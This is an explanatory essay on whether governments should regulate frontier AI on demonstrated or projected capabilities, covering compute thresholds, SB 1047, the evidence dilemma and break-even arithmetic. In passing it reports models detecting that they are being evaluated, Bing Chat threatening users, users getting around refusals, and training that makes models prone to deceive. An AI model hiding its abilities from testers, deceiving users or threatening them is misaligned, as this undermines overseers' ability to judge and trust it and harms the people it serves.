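# Regulating AI on demonstrated versus projected capabilities

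## What it means to regulate on a demonstrated or a projected capability

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly because a capable system can help people do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Lawmakers can place duties on a developer once one of its models has shown a dangerous ability, or they can act earlier because forecasts suggest that models will soon have it. Much of the disagreement over AI law concerns this choice.

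### Basic terms

A *demonstrated capability* is something that a test or real use has shown a particular AI model to do. A *projected capability* is something that forecasters expect a present or future model to be able to do, although nobody has yet shown it. The two differ in the kind of evidence behind them, and a projection can rest on very good evidence. For example, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

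Most of the argument is about *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. This group changes quickly, so a rule for "frontier models" covers different products from one year to the next. In March 2025 the group included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, but today's leading models are far more capable.

The *trigger* of a rule is the fact that brings its duties into force, such as a test result, an amount of computing or a harm. Many triggers rely on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a capability nobody has measured directly. The usual proxy is training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). (FLOPS is a measure of hardware speed, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains.) A *compute threshold* is a trigger at a fixed number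 of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵, and a 2023 American executive order, which the next administration rescinded, had one at 10²⁶.

In their own safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of capability that call for stronger security and tighter controls on release, while regulators have used compute, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Regulators chose compute for a practical reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but that people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained, or even released.

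### Evidence and timing are separate choices

Legal duties come in two broad forms. Under a *licensing regime*, nobody may train, release or export a model without official permission. Under a *liability regime*, a developer pays for harm, usually after it has happened. Like licences, reporting duties apply before anything has gone wrong, but they do not give officials the power to refuse permission.

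Lawmakers decide separately whether to base a rule on demonstrated or projected capabilities and whether the rule applies before or after harm. All four combinations exist, so licensing need not depend on forecasts, nor liability on demonstrated capabilities.

| | Operates before harm | Operates after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrated capability** | EU AI Act, Annex XIII: the regulator can take benchmark and test results into account when it decides that a model poses systemic risk | Ordinary negligence law: a court orders a company to pay for harm that its carelessness caused |
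| **Projected capability** | EU AI Act, compute threshold: extra duties for models whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP | US Price-Anderson Act (1957): reactor operators must hold insurance that pays the victims of a nuclear accident |

The nuclear example is the least obvious. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act when commercial nuclear power had barely begun in the United States, so the accident it provided for was a projection, but compensation comes only after an accident. The negligence entry also needs a qualification. Courts ask what a careful company would have foreseen, so negligence depends partly on forecasts, whereas strict liability makes a company pay however careful it was. A liability rule can also change conduct before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

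### One model from plan to harm

An invented model, here called Larch, shows when each kind of rule could apply. Its developer plans to use 20,000 chips for 100 days, and expects each chip to perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute will be

20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer knows this figure before training starts because it needs it for its budget. A compute threshold or a licence to train can therefore apply at the planning stage. Larch would exceed the European threshold sevenfold and fall short of the old American one, but nobody can yet say what it will be able to do.

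Training then begins, and the running total passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the fifteenth day. A rule about training data or protecting the model from theft has to apply by this point to do much good. Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its *determination time*. They conclude that a government can hardly require particular practices during training if the developer learns only after release that the rule covers its model.

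After training, the developer runs *capability evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do. It gives Larch twenty programs, each with a security flaw, and Larch finds the flaw in three. Engineers then supply debugging tools and allow repeated attempts, and the score rises to eleven. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*. The result can trigger an *if-then rule*, a duty that lawmakers or the company set in advance and that takes effect only when a model shows a stated capability. If existing tools already find nine of the eleven flaws, Larch's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people could do without it, is much smaller than one would infer from its score. Finding flaws is also a *dual-use* ability, meaning it has both civilian and harmful uses, because defenders and attackers both need it.

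The next stage is release. If the law requires a licence to deploy, it applies here, and the official who decides has test results to go on. Once the model has customers, its number of users can be measured. European law already treats an online platform differently when it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that an AI law could use a similar trigger.

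Eight months later, a criminal uses Larch to get into a hospital's network. A duty to report incidents applies within days, and the hospital can sue. By then everyone knows a good deal about Larch's abilities, but if the developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

Some proposals use projected and demonstrated capabilities in sequence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release if they showed an unacceptable risk. The plan would thus select models for testing based on projected capability and keep them off the market based on demonstrated capability. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models the law would cover.

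### Two errors

A government that acts on uncertain evidence may regulate a danger that never comes. Developers then pay for tests and paperwork that benefit no one, and some useful products arrive late or not at all. Early rules may also prove ineffective. If the government waits, society may be unprepared for a danger that does come, and people may suffer harm that a rule would have prevented. Prevention may even become impossible if capabilities jump. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety.

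A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a danger will arrive with probability *p*. An early rule costs *C* whether or not it arrives. If it does arrive, the early rule prevents damage worth *D* that a later rule would come too late to prevent. On average the early rule pays for itself when

*p* × *D* > *C*.

An early rule that costs $1 billion and could prevent $50 billion in damage is worthwhile if the danger has more than a 2% chance of arising. So a person can think a danger unlikely and still favour an early rule if the damage would be large enough.

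Each quantity is open to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts in 2025 put some of the most serious AI risks anywhere from a few months to several decades away, so *p* is very uncertain. *D* depends on *regulatory lag*, the time between a capability's appearance and the first rule that effectively governs it. If officials can respond within weeks and the harm would take years to develop, *D* is close to zero and waiting does almost no harm.

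The formula also assumes that the early rule works, which Amodei doubts about the laws proposed in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic thought at the time that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, but nobody knew exactly what form the risk would take or how best to test for it, so a law could have imposed pointless requirements and still missed the real source of danger. If an early rule has only a one-in-four chance of working, the bar in the example rises from 2% to 8%.

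### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described why it is hard to avoid both errors at once. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that society can still control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that many scholars cite it without reading much further.

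A shortage of research is only part of the reason a technology's effects are hard to know early. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economic life. Cars are a good example. In a House of Lords debate on motor traffic in July 1908, a speaker cited a Royal Commission that had no doubt about the nuisance of road dust and had proposed changes to cars, road surfaces and speeds (Hansard, 1908). Tarred roads largely solved the dust problem. Exhaust fumes and cities that people could hardly cross without a car were much harder to foresee in 1908 and to undo later.

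Control gets harder because other things come to depend on the technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment. He also found that technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, are especially hard to correct. Frontier AI has at least the high capital costs and the specialised infrastructure, including dedicated chips and data centres.

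Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to reverse, keeping several technical options open and continuing to look for mistakes after the decision. He also thought that experience with similar technologies could help people avoid the biggest errors even when they knew little about the new one. Anthropic's policy, as Amodei describes it, is similar. The company first supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that lawmakers would have evidence for a more precise law later. In 2026, after its Claude Mythos Preview model had shown serious cybersecurity risks, it began asking for binding rules.

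How well the dilemma fits AI is debatable. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces it to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power, and questions whether any of them hold for modern science and technology. The assumption about time looks weakest for AI. A car's effects on a city appear only after years of driving, but a developer can learn about a model's hacking ability in the weeks between training and release, when few people depend on the model and withholding it is still easy. Collingridge's sequence still holds for effects that arise from mass use, such as changes in employment.

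### Where the line blurs

The two kinds of evidence overlap, because using a test result to judge real-world danger requires a prediction. A score on twenty flawed programs shows what Larch did with those programs, under the test conditions and with the help engineers gave it. Whether it could get a criminal into a hospital's network has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong in either direction. Exam-style scores can be a poor guide to performance in actual use, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so tests may understate the danger they pose.

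Developers' decisions in 2025, several of which Bommasani and colleagues collect, show how much projection goes into interpreting a test. OpenAI reported that its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and it expected them to do so soon. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, which meant that a revision within months might reach the level the company considered critical. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Nobody had demonstrated the dangerous capability in any of these cases, yet each company relied on tests of an existing model. An if-then rule needs to specify whether such results are enough to trigger it.

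Compute thresholds rely on both a measurement and a forecast. A regulator with access to the records can check how many operations a training run used, but the AI Act uses that number to presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", which is a forecast. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this works only if someone can measure or report compute reliably, and if the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones and continues to do so as the field advances. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses another measurement that researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be. This is pretraining loss, which measures how well the model compresses text after the first stage of its training. It does not reflect what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code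 and solve scientific problems.

A training compute threshold is a forecast of capability, so it can be wrong even when the computing is counted correctly. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four ways a developer could obtain frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model it already has, or spending more computing when the model runs, which adds nothing to the training total. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature on compute thresholds. Some researchers defend them if governments design them well, others reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. Bommasani and colleagues would keep them at most as a low-cost first filter to pick out developers for closer scrutiny.

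In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if strong models need this little compute, international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already be missing some of the places where people could train them. Lowering the threshold tenfold adjusts its forecast of capability for the algorithmic gains so far, and regulators will have to lower the threshold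 again if training keeps getting more efficient.

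## The case for waiting until a capability is demonstrated

Many people who want governments to wait agree that AI could become dangerous. They think that lawmakers will write a better law once they can see what the danger is, and that the delay will do little harm. They made the case most fully in 2024, when California's legislature was debating a bill called SB 1047.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), its main provisions would have required developers to submit plans to test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", and let the state sue a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to such a harm. Critical harms meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill applied to no model then available to the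 public, so the case for it rested on a forecast about larger ones.

### Ball's three premises

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, called the bill premature. He wanted to wait for clearer evidence of catastrophic risk, though he said it would not necessarily shock him if that evidence came soon. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter, he answered people who said that by then it would be too late. To think so, he argued, one has to believe three things at once:

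1. Models will leap from being almost harmless to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will adequately control those models.
3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that suddenly became good at finding weak points could make a lot of damage possible at once. He thought something similar could happen with biological weapons but was less sure, because making one takes equipment and many physical steps that a model cannot supply.

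He saw four ways in which control could fail, any one of which would be enough:

- A company could publish the files of a new frontier model for anyone to download. This would take billions of dollars and an extreme commitment to openness, and in 2024 the leading developers kept their models closed.
- A closed developer could control its model badly. Ball replied that these companies can watch how customers use a model and cut off abusers, and that getting around a model's safeguards leaves a pattern of activity they can detect.
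- Meta or another open developer could copy a closed model already known to be dangerous and publish the copy. Ball thought that such companies had too many investors, employees and outside observers to do this.
- A hostile state could build a dangerous model itself, but a Californian law would not stop it.

Ball doubted that governments would ignore evidence of catastrophic capabilities. He pointed to the pandemic, when American governments took control of much of daily life within weeks. California's legislature had come close to regulating frontier models without any such evidence, and he expected it to move faster if evidence appeared. He also expected evidence to prompt the federal government to act, which he preferred to fifty states acting separately. He thought regulating new technologies for speculative risks would set an unwise precedent, and wrote that "hunches—my own included—are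 insufficient justification for public policy".

Much of the argument's force comes from requiring all three beliefs to be true. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. But they are probably not independent. A sudden leap would leave developers less time to build safeguards and officials less time to notice, so anyone who expects a leap should also raise the odds of the other two. One in eight is also a high probability for a catastrophe, well above the 2% at which a $1 billion rule that could prevent $50 billion in damage breaks even. If the three beliefs are independent and equally likely, each must have a chance of about 27% or less for the combined probability to fall below 2%.

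Later events have weakened Ball's answer about closed developers the most. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models involved, so watching customers for signs of abuse could not have helped.

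The premise about indifference also leaves out the possibility that officials care a great deal and still have nothing ready. When the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, it had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Ball had hoped that waiting would produce a precise law based on evidence.

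### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His message to the legislature gives mixed support to the case for waiting, although people often cite the veto as a victory for it. Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that California must adopt safety protocols. He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A trajectory analysis is a kind of forecast, so he was asking for projections based on data and did not insist on a demonstration first.

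He objected mainly that a threshold based on cost and computing power would put strict standards on a large model doing the most basic tasks and miss small specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He wanted the law to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example that supports Newsom's point about small models. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. But this example supports a different or wider rule at least as much as a later one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, opposed regulating AI according to the setting in which it is used. He argued that if companies are allowed to develop unsafe systems, the state cannot enforce limits on what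 users do with them.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers' concessions to opponents included dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million.

### The demand for evidence of marginal risk

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Three months after the veto, he argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should write new rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Until then, he pointed out, the laws that already govern computer systems also apply to AI.

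Casado supported this with two forecasts that had turned out wrong. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but much stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. People had also feared that deepfakes would swing the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. Both cases are good reasons to be cautious about forecasts of particular harms, but they are weak evidence about what later models would be able to do.

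His definition of marginal risk is also unusually strict. He counts only a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy", as internet worms did. A model that made ordinary hacking ten times cheaper would add a great deal of risk in the usual sense but might not meet his definition. Under his test, a government might never have enough evidence to act, even after serious harm.

He is open about his interest in the outcome. At a conference covered by Fortune (2024), he said that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should not drive the conversation, but that he had been driving it in the fight over SB 1047. He hoped academics would take over.

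### How much evidence, and for which policies

Seventeen researchers, including Dawn Song, Fei-Fei Li and Rishi Bommasani, who later helped write the California report, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in 2024. The paper argues that the standard of proof should depend on the policy. If lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Under this principle, a ban or a licence would need strong evidence, and a reporting duty would need much less.

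By July 2025 the group had grown to twenty and was more specific about how governments should get the evidence. It wanted them to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers from lawsuits when they probe a model's safeguards in good faith. It also suggested that people who disagree about when evidence will arrive could still agree in advance on how to respond to it. The group therefore wanted governments to act while the evidence was still incomplete.

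A review of forecasts from the research organisation RAND comes to a similar position. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, examine predictions of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and ask what governments should do when the predictions disagree. They match different policies to different evidence:

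| Policy | What it should respond to |
|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | Demonstrated capabilities, and whether these change the real balance between attackers and defenders |
| Help for workers | Observed effects such as job losses, with the means to respond built in advance |
| Research funding, infrastructure and training | None of these; it should continue whatever the forecasts say |

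Their warning in the last row, against stopping and starting as timeline estimates shift, is about support for innovation, where research programmes take years to produce results, not about safety rules.

On safety, they set a lower threshold for action than Ball did. They write that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it, so officials need to test models before release. They also want governments to plan on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous surprise would be far worse than building a testing capacity too early. The duty would therefore begin only once a capability is demonstrated, but governments would have to build the means to detect it beforehand, based on a forecast.

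Sarma and colleagues also explain how overreacting to short timelines could do harm. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, restrictions on open models concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly written rules can hinder defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the research that never took place. And if the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies precaution, it can justify almost any level of precaution.

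### Regulating conduct and leaving capabilities alone

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the evidence group's authors, goes further and argues that even a demonstrated capability is the wrong thing to regulate. The law punishes people for committing crimes, though everyone is capable of them. He would treat AI the same way, so that whatever is illegal for a human stays illegal when an AI does it or helps with it, and "regulation should not reach beyond that boundary".

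Stoica argues that people can ask a general-purpose system to do almost anything, with any tool and in any setting, so a test before release would have to cover all of these, including tools that nobody has invented yet. He therefore wants independent assessors to keep monitoring how systems behave in real use, and would protect companies from some liability if they monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly. Casado has moved in the same direction, arguing on the a16z podcast for regulating how people use AI rather than how companies develop it.

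The comparison with people is weak because societies do restrict dangerous abilities before anyone misuses them, for instance by controlling who may own explosives. Stoica mentions that drivers and doctors have to qualify before they start, and he would keep testing before release as a "baseline". He therefore concedes part of the case for looking at capabilities, but leaves open what should happen when a model shows alarming capabilities in testing.

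Punishing the act also works badly when the harm is enormous or the culprit has nothing to lose. Ball, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said terrorists who used AI to start a pandemic would be liable for it, but implied that suing them would be futile. He thought AI companies had some responsibility for reducing such well-known risks.

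Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training can make a model prone to deceive, which its users can hardly detect. They also warn that rules about use can be very burdensome. Under a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. That criticism doesn't apply to Stoica's version, which adds no new prohibitions. The cyberattacks of 2026 are a harder case for him. His principle would cover them, since hacking is illegal whoever does it, but assessors who watched only products in use would have learned of them too late.

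### Who produces the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to making lawmakers wait for a lot of it. They argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample and that requiring a high standard of evidence makes it harder to collect more.

Companies decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Some effects are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily find openly hostile statements about a group in a model's output, for example, while subtler biases in its associations persist. Past experience can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes helped engineers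 discount the warnings.

A high bar then slows the search for better evidence, since companies have a reason not to write down what they find. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in court. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that laws that take effect when a model shows a dangerous property would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating, at a time when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to wait until a capability is demonstrated, because demonstrating it requires someone to investigate.

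Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier ones by printing three unattributed passages and inviting readers to guess which is about AI. The passages, which are hard to tell apart, come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a letter that members of Congress sent to Newsom about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen evidence-first authors had company ties that their article did not disclose, including ties to Meta and to the data firm Databricks, which Stoica co-founded.

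"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print a nutrition label is process regulation. The paper argues that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because they produce information. It proposes fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

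### What the evidence-first side can answer

The resemblance to the tobacco industry's arguments shows less than it seems to, because someone who correctly thought the evidence was thin would say much the same thing as someone paid to say so. Tobacco companies were also disputing harm that researchers had already documented, so honestly applying a rule of acting on demonstrated harm would have led to regulation. Climate change is the better precedent for Casper and colleagues' argument, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone could detect it. The evidence group conceded in 2025 that people had used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, giving tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. It also listed its members' business interests.

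Biased evidence is also a problem for early action. AI companies can have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their next models will do, and a forecast is harder to check than a test result. Projections based on skewed published evidence will also be skewed.

The two sides agree on a good deal once they separate bans from disclosure. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify delaying substantive rules, and the evidence group wants more disclosure now. They still disagree, in part, about which companies the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules because a badly drawn line would at worst make some company do unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call "practically negligible". The evidence group opposes absolute reliance on training compute or cost. Companies also worry that the information they hand over will lead to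 stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from it.

### Ball since 2024

Ball hasn't retracted his 2024 argument, but he now supports much more regulation than he did then. Soon after the veto, he told the Lawfare podcast that making safety plans transparent was a good idea for the industry. By July 2025, he and Ramakrishnan were arguing that frontier regulation should be anticipatory, helping the public and officials understand risks before clearly dangerous properties emerge. They would apply it to companies that spend heavily on AI research, for example $1 billion a year, so that the law would not depend on any particular model's capabilities.

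He remained wary of regulating too early. After five months on the White House staff, he told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. But he also said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules can commit society to a poor course. Wiblin, who interviewed him, quotes him as saying that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

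In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, as Froman recounts in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Responding in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball called the government's concerns about catastrophic risk serious and said that officials who had dismissed them had made a mistake. He criticised the controls because no developer could find out what it had to do to get permission.

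Dean Ball instead proposed turning the state laws on publishing safety plans into a federal law and having private experts, whom the government might license, audit the largest laboratories. He was about to join OpenAI to build a policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his new employer would be among the companies audited.

His support for new rules after models had shown dangerous abilities is consistent with what he wrote in 2024. The form those rules might take is a bigger change. One option he raises would bar a large laboratory from working in the field without an auditor's certificate, which would amount to licensing the company.

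## The case for acting on projected capabilities

Ball's case for waiting depends on governments being able to respond effectively after a model has shown a dangerous ability. People who want earlier rules doubt this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out reasons for this doubt a year before the fight over SB 1047. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models the rules could have covered.

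The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have dangerous abilities, because many of the duties it proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a model had such abilities. It did not treat any model then on the market as that dangerous, but nobody could reliably predict when one would be, so it proposed that regulators assume the next generation might be. As a first way to pick out such models, it suggested a very large amount of training compute, around 10²⁶ FLOP. Under its proposals, developers would register, assess risks before release and let outside experts examine their models. Governments might also require a licence to release a model, or even to train one.

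### Why a demonstration may come too late

Dangerous abilities can appear with little warning. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills have appeared abruptly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. A test that gives no credit for nearly right answers will show a jump even if the model is improving steadily. The jump may still matter for safety, since a break-in does harm only if it succeeds.

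A model can also become more capable after its release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and giving it tools such as a search engine also helps. A test on release day can therefore miss abilities that users discover a year later. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals.

Capabilities can also spread quickly through copying. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Within a week of Meta giving researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up a trained model, people had posted them on several websites without permission. Matching another company's model took longer. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced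 GPT-3, and outside researchers needed two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them. If a government learns what the model can do only after that, it can punish people who misuse the model, but banning it will achieve little. Apart from the deaths that misuse might cause, the release of weights is the main irreversible event in this case.

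The copying times also give some support to waiting until a capability is demonstrated. If rivals need seven months or two years to match a dangerous model, a government could use that time to stop anyone publishing a similar one. But theft gives no such warning, and can happen before release, when outsiders may not know the model exists.

### When delay multiplies the cost

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat AI as a complex system, whose many parts affect each other so that a small fault can spread widely. They argue that in such systems the costs of delay often grow multiplicatively, while the costs of early action often grow additively.

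Suppose a harm costs $1 million in its first month and its monthly cost doubles every month. It would cost $64 million in the seventh month and about $4 billion in the thirteenth. Safeguards at $10 million a month would cost $120 million over the first year. Acting a few months too late can therefore cost billions, far more than the tens of millions wasted by acting a few months too soon.

Some supporters of acting on projected capabilities compare AI regulation to closing borders in a pandemic. Closing borders does the most good at the start, when officials know least, and may do almost nothing once the disease is everywhere. The case for a strong measure can therefore weaken even as the evidence of danger improves. These supporters want regulators to act on incomplete information, for instance by tightening safety standards when interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make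 a model misbehave) suggest a dangerous ability, before the final results are in.

Regulating AI on projected capabilities is a version of the precautionary principle, which allows governments to restrict an activity before anyone has conclusively established the risk. Critics say that the principle fails a cost-benefit test because it leaves out what society loses when a technology arrives late. Kolt and colleagues answer by limiting the principle to risks that would spread quickly through connected systems, such as a fault in AI that controls critical infrastructure. They expect AI in isolated settings to be less dangerous, and they leave the question of which uses qualify to later research.

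That research matters, because the harm from acting early can grow too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argues for slowing down, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would also mean that people die who could have been cured.

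### A break-even model

In the simple formula *p* × *D* > *C*, the size of *D*, the damage that only an early rule prevents, depends on what a late rule could still do. Let *L* be the whole loss if the danger arrives, *e* the share of it that early action averts, and *r* the smaller share that late action averts. Leaving the cost of late action aside, early action pays when

*p* × *L* × (*e* − *r*) > *C*.

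Suppose an early rule costs $2 billion and would avert half of a possible $500 billion loss (*e* = 0.5), while a late rule would avert 30% of it (*r* = 0.3). The early rule averts $100 billion more, so it breaks even if the probability of the loss is 2%. If officials can react faster and a late rule averts 45% of the loss, the early rule's advantage shrinks to $25 billion and the break-even probability rises to 8%. Someone who considers the two values of *r* equally likely should use their average, 0.375, which gives a break-even probability of 3.2%.

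Two people can therefore agree on how likely the danger is and still disagree about acting early, because they disagree about governments.

| Term | In the example | The disputed facts behind it |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, probability of the danger | 2% or 8% to break even | How fast capabilities will advance, and whether an ability shown in a test leads to real harm |
| *L*, loss if it arrives | $500 billion | How far the harm would spread, and whether defenders would have the same tools as attackers |
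| *e*, share averted by acting early | 0.5 | Whether lawmakers can tell what to require, and whether rivals and other countries would follow |
| *r*, share averted by acting late | 0.3 or 0.45 | How much warning a demonstration gives, how fast officials move, and whether the weights are already public |
| *C*, cost of acting early | $2 billion | Paperwork, delayed products, and any loss of competition |

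Leaving out the cost of late action makes little difference here. If a late rule also costs $2 billion, but the government needs it only if the danger appears, which has a 2% probability, its expected cost is $40 million.

The formula has other, more important omissions. It treats regulating early or late as a one-time choice, and it leaves out what a government learns in the meantime, which may improve the later rule. Governments can also prepare without regulating. If spending on testing and emergency plans raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.4, the improvement would be worth $1 billion at a probability of 2%, and the break-even point for the early rule would double to 4%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy paper that recommends something like this for the United States. The paper's reasoning is that nobody knows how AI will develop, so the government should spend now on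 expertise, monitoring and crisis plans that keep its options open.

The formula also uses a single value for the loss, although the possible losses range from a brief setback for a few companies to human extinction. And because it counts only totals, it doesn't show whether the rule protects the same people it burdens.

### Speed limits on AI that improves AI

The proposals of 2023 mostly concerned what people might do with a model, while several from 2026 concern how AI companies use their own models. The companies increasingly use them to build better ones, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. If AI eventually did all of this work, each generation could arrive faster than the last, and people might no longer understand how the systems worked.

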